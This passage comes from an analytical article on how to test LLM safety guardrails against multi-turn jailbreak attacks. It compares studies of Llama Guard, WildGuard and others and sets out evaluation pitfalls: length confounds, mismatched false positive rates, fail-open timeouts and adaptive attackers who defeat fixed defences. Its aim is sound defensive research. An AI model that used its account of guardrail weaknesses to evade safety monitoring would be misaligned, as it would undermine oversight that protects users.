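Llama Guard detects harmful content, and a failed attack can contain requests as harmful as those in a successful one. A guardrail that gave every conversation the same high score would have flagged every attack but had an AUC of 0.5, because it would not have separated successful attacks from failed ones. Removing the sixth turn also removes any remaining replies that the judge counted as successes, because attacks ended once they succeeded. Llama Guard's drop towards 0.5 is therefore roughly what one would expect from a content classifier. PsychoPass also had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of attack.

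The two studies differ more in how they score guardrails than in what they found about Llama Guard's abilities. Llama Guard ranked second largely because it had low delay and few false positives. It also made almost no difference against ActorAttack in the test by Wang and colleagues.

### What makes a test informative

PsychoPass also shows how easily a test can measure the wrong thing, in this case conversation length. Its AUC on all 7,525 conversations was 0.991, but every failed attack lasted exactly eight turns and successful ones averaged 3.3, so a program that only counted turns could do nearly as well. Leaving the number of turns out of the input did not help, because the length of the path still reflected it. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 only when Ozmen and Majumdar cut all the conversations to six turns. They estimate that conversation length accounted for about 95% of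 the original separation between failed and successful attacks.

A test of multi-turn detection needs long harmless conversations, with about the same range of lengths and subjects as the attacks. Wang and colleagues used only single harmless prompts, so their false positive rates do not show how often a guardrail would interrupt a user over eight or 50 turns. Ozmen and Majumdar used no harmless conversations. A test also needs about 3,000 harmless conversations to confirm a false positive rate below 0.1%, even if the guardrail raises no false alarms.

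For each attack, testers need to label both the first turn at which a careful reader could recognise the purpose and the first turn at which the model gives a harmful reply. If these are the fifth and seventh turns, an alarm at the fifth or sixth is in time, while an alarm at the seventh helps only if the service has held back the reply.

An alarm at the second turn of an attack may be a false alarm that was right only by chance. The tester can check by including harmless conversations with the same opening. If the guardrail flags those as well, it has not recognised the attack early. People sometimes disagree about which turn makes a conversation's purpose clear, so a good test has several people label each conversation and reports how often they agree.

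A fair test also compares guardrails at the same false positive rate. If one flags 22.1% of harmless prompts and another 5%, the first will usually catch more attacks because it flags more of everything. Even a program that flagged 22.1% of prompts at random would cut the success of a single-prompt attack by about a fifth. Testers should therefore adjust each guardrail's threshold until all of them flag the same share of the same harmless conversations, then compare recall. Anthropic did this with WildChat when it compared its own classifiers. For a generative guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe", the tester can usually use the probability of the word "unsafe" as the score.

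Tests should measure response times under concurrent requests. Artificial Analysis sent one request at a time and discarded the first 20, which is a sound way to compare the models themselves but leaves out queueing. A more useful test would replay whole conversations at several request rates, with realistic pauses between turns, so that caches fill and expire as they would in use. It would report p99 latency and recall at each rate. If the service fails open, an attack whose check times out should count as missed. A large guard model that scores better than a smaller one on an idle machine could then score worse at peak load.

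Finally, tests should let attackers *respond to the defence*. GuardReasoner stopped about half of the ActorAttack attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but those attempts were fixed in advance. It stopped no measurable share of the attacks from X-Teaming, which could revise its messages. X-Teaming is also a stronger attack to begin with, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that attackers who adapt can defeat most defences that had looked strong in their own published tests.

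When attackers can adapt to the guardrail, testers have to report how many attempts the attackers had, how long they worked and whether they could see the guardrail's decisions. A guardrail is much weaker if attacks succeed 10% of the time after one attempt than if they reach that rate only after 100 attempts. Fixed attacks are still useful for checking whether an update has made a guardrail worse, because testers can run the same attacks on each version.

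### Figures that cannot be compared

Some published figures have the same name and unit but measure different things.

- **Delay.** WildGuard took 744 ms per check in the tests by Minko and colleagues, while Wang and colleagues call the delay from its prompt check negligible. The first figure is the time for the check itself. The second is the change in the total response time, which includes the time saved on blocked prompts.
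- **Share of attacks let pass.** WildGuard let 75.7% of ActorAttack attempts pass when it judged prompts and 14.8% when it also had the reply. For prompts, Wang and colleagues counted every attack that WildGuard allowed, including those the main model then refused. For replies, they counted only harmful ones. The final success rates, 15.0% and 14.8%, were nearly the same.
- **F1 scores.** Like precision, F1 depends on the share of attacks in the test. DeepContext scored 0.84 when about one conversation in five was an attack. With the same recall and false positive rate, it would score about 0.72 if 7% were attacks, which is roughly the share of toxic prompts in the largest collection that Artificial Analysis used.
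- **Attack success rates.** Cisco counted successes per attack on models without a guardrail. Wang and colleagues counted attacks that defeated both the guardrail and the model. Anthropic counted strategies that worked on most of a set of questions, per million queries.
- **Overall scores.** In the ranking by Wang and colleagues, the best and worst systems set the ends of each scale. Removing one very slow guardrail would change the delay scores of all the others, so their totals cannot be set beside those of another test.
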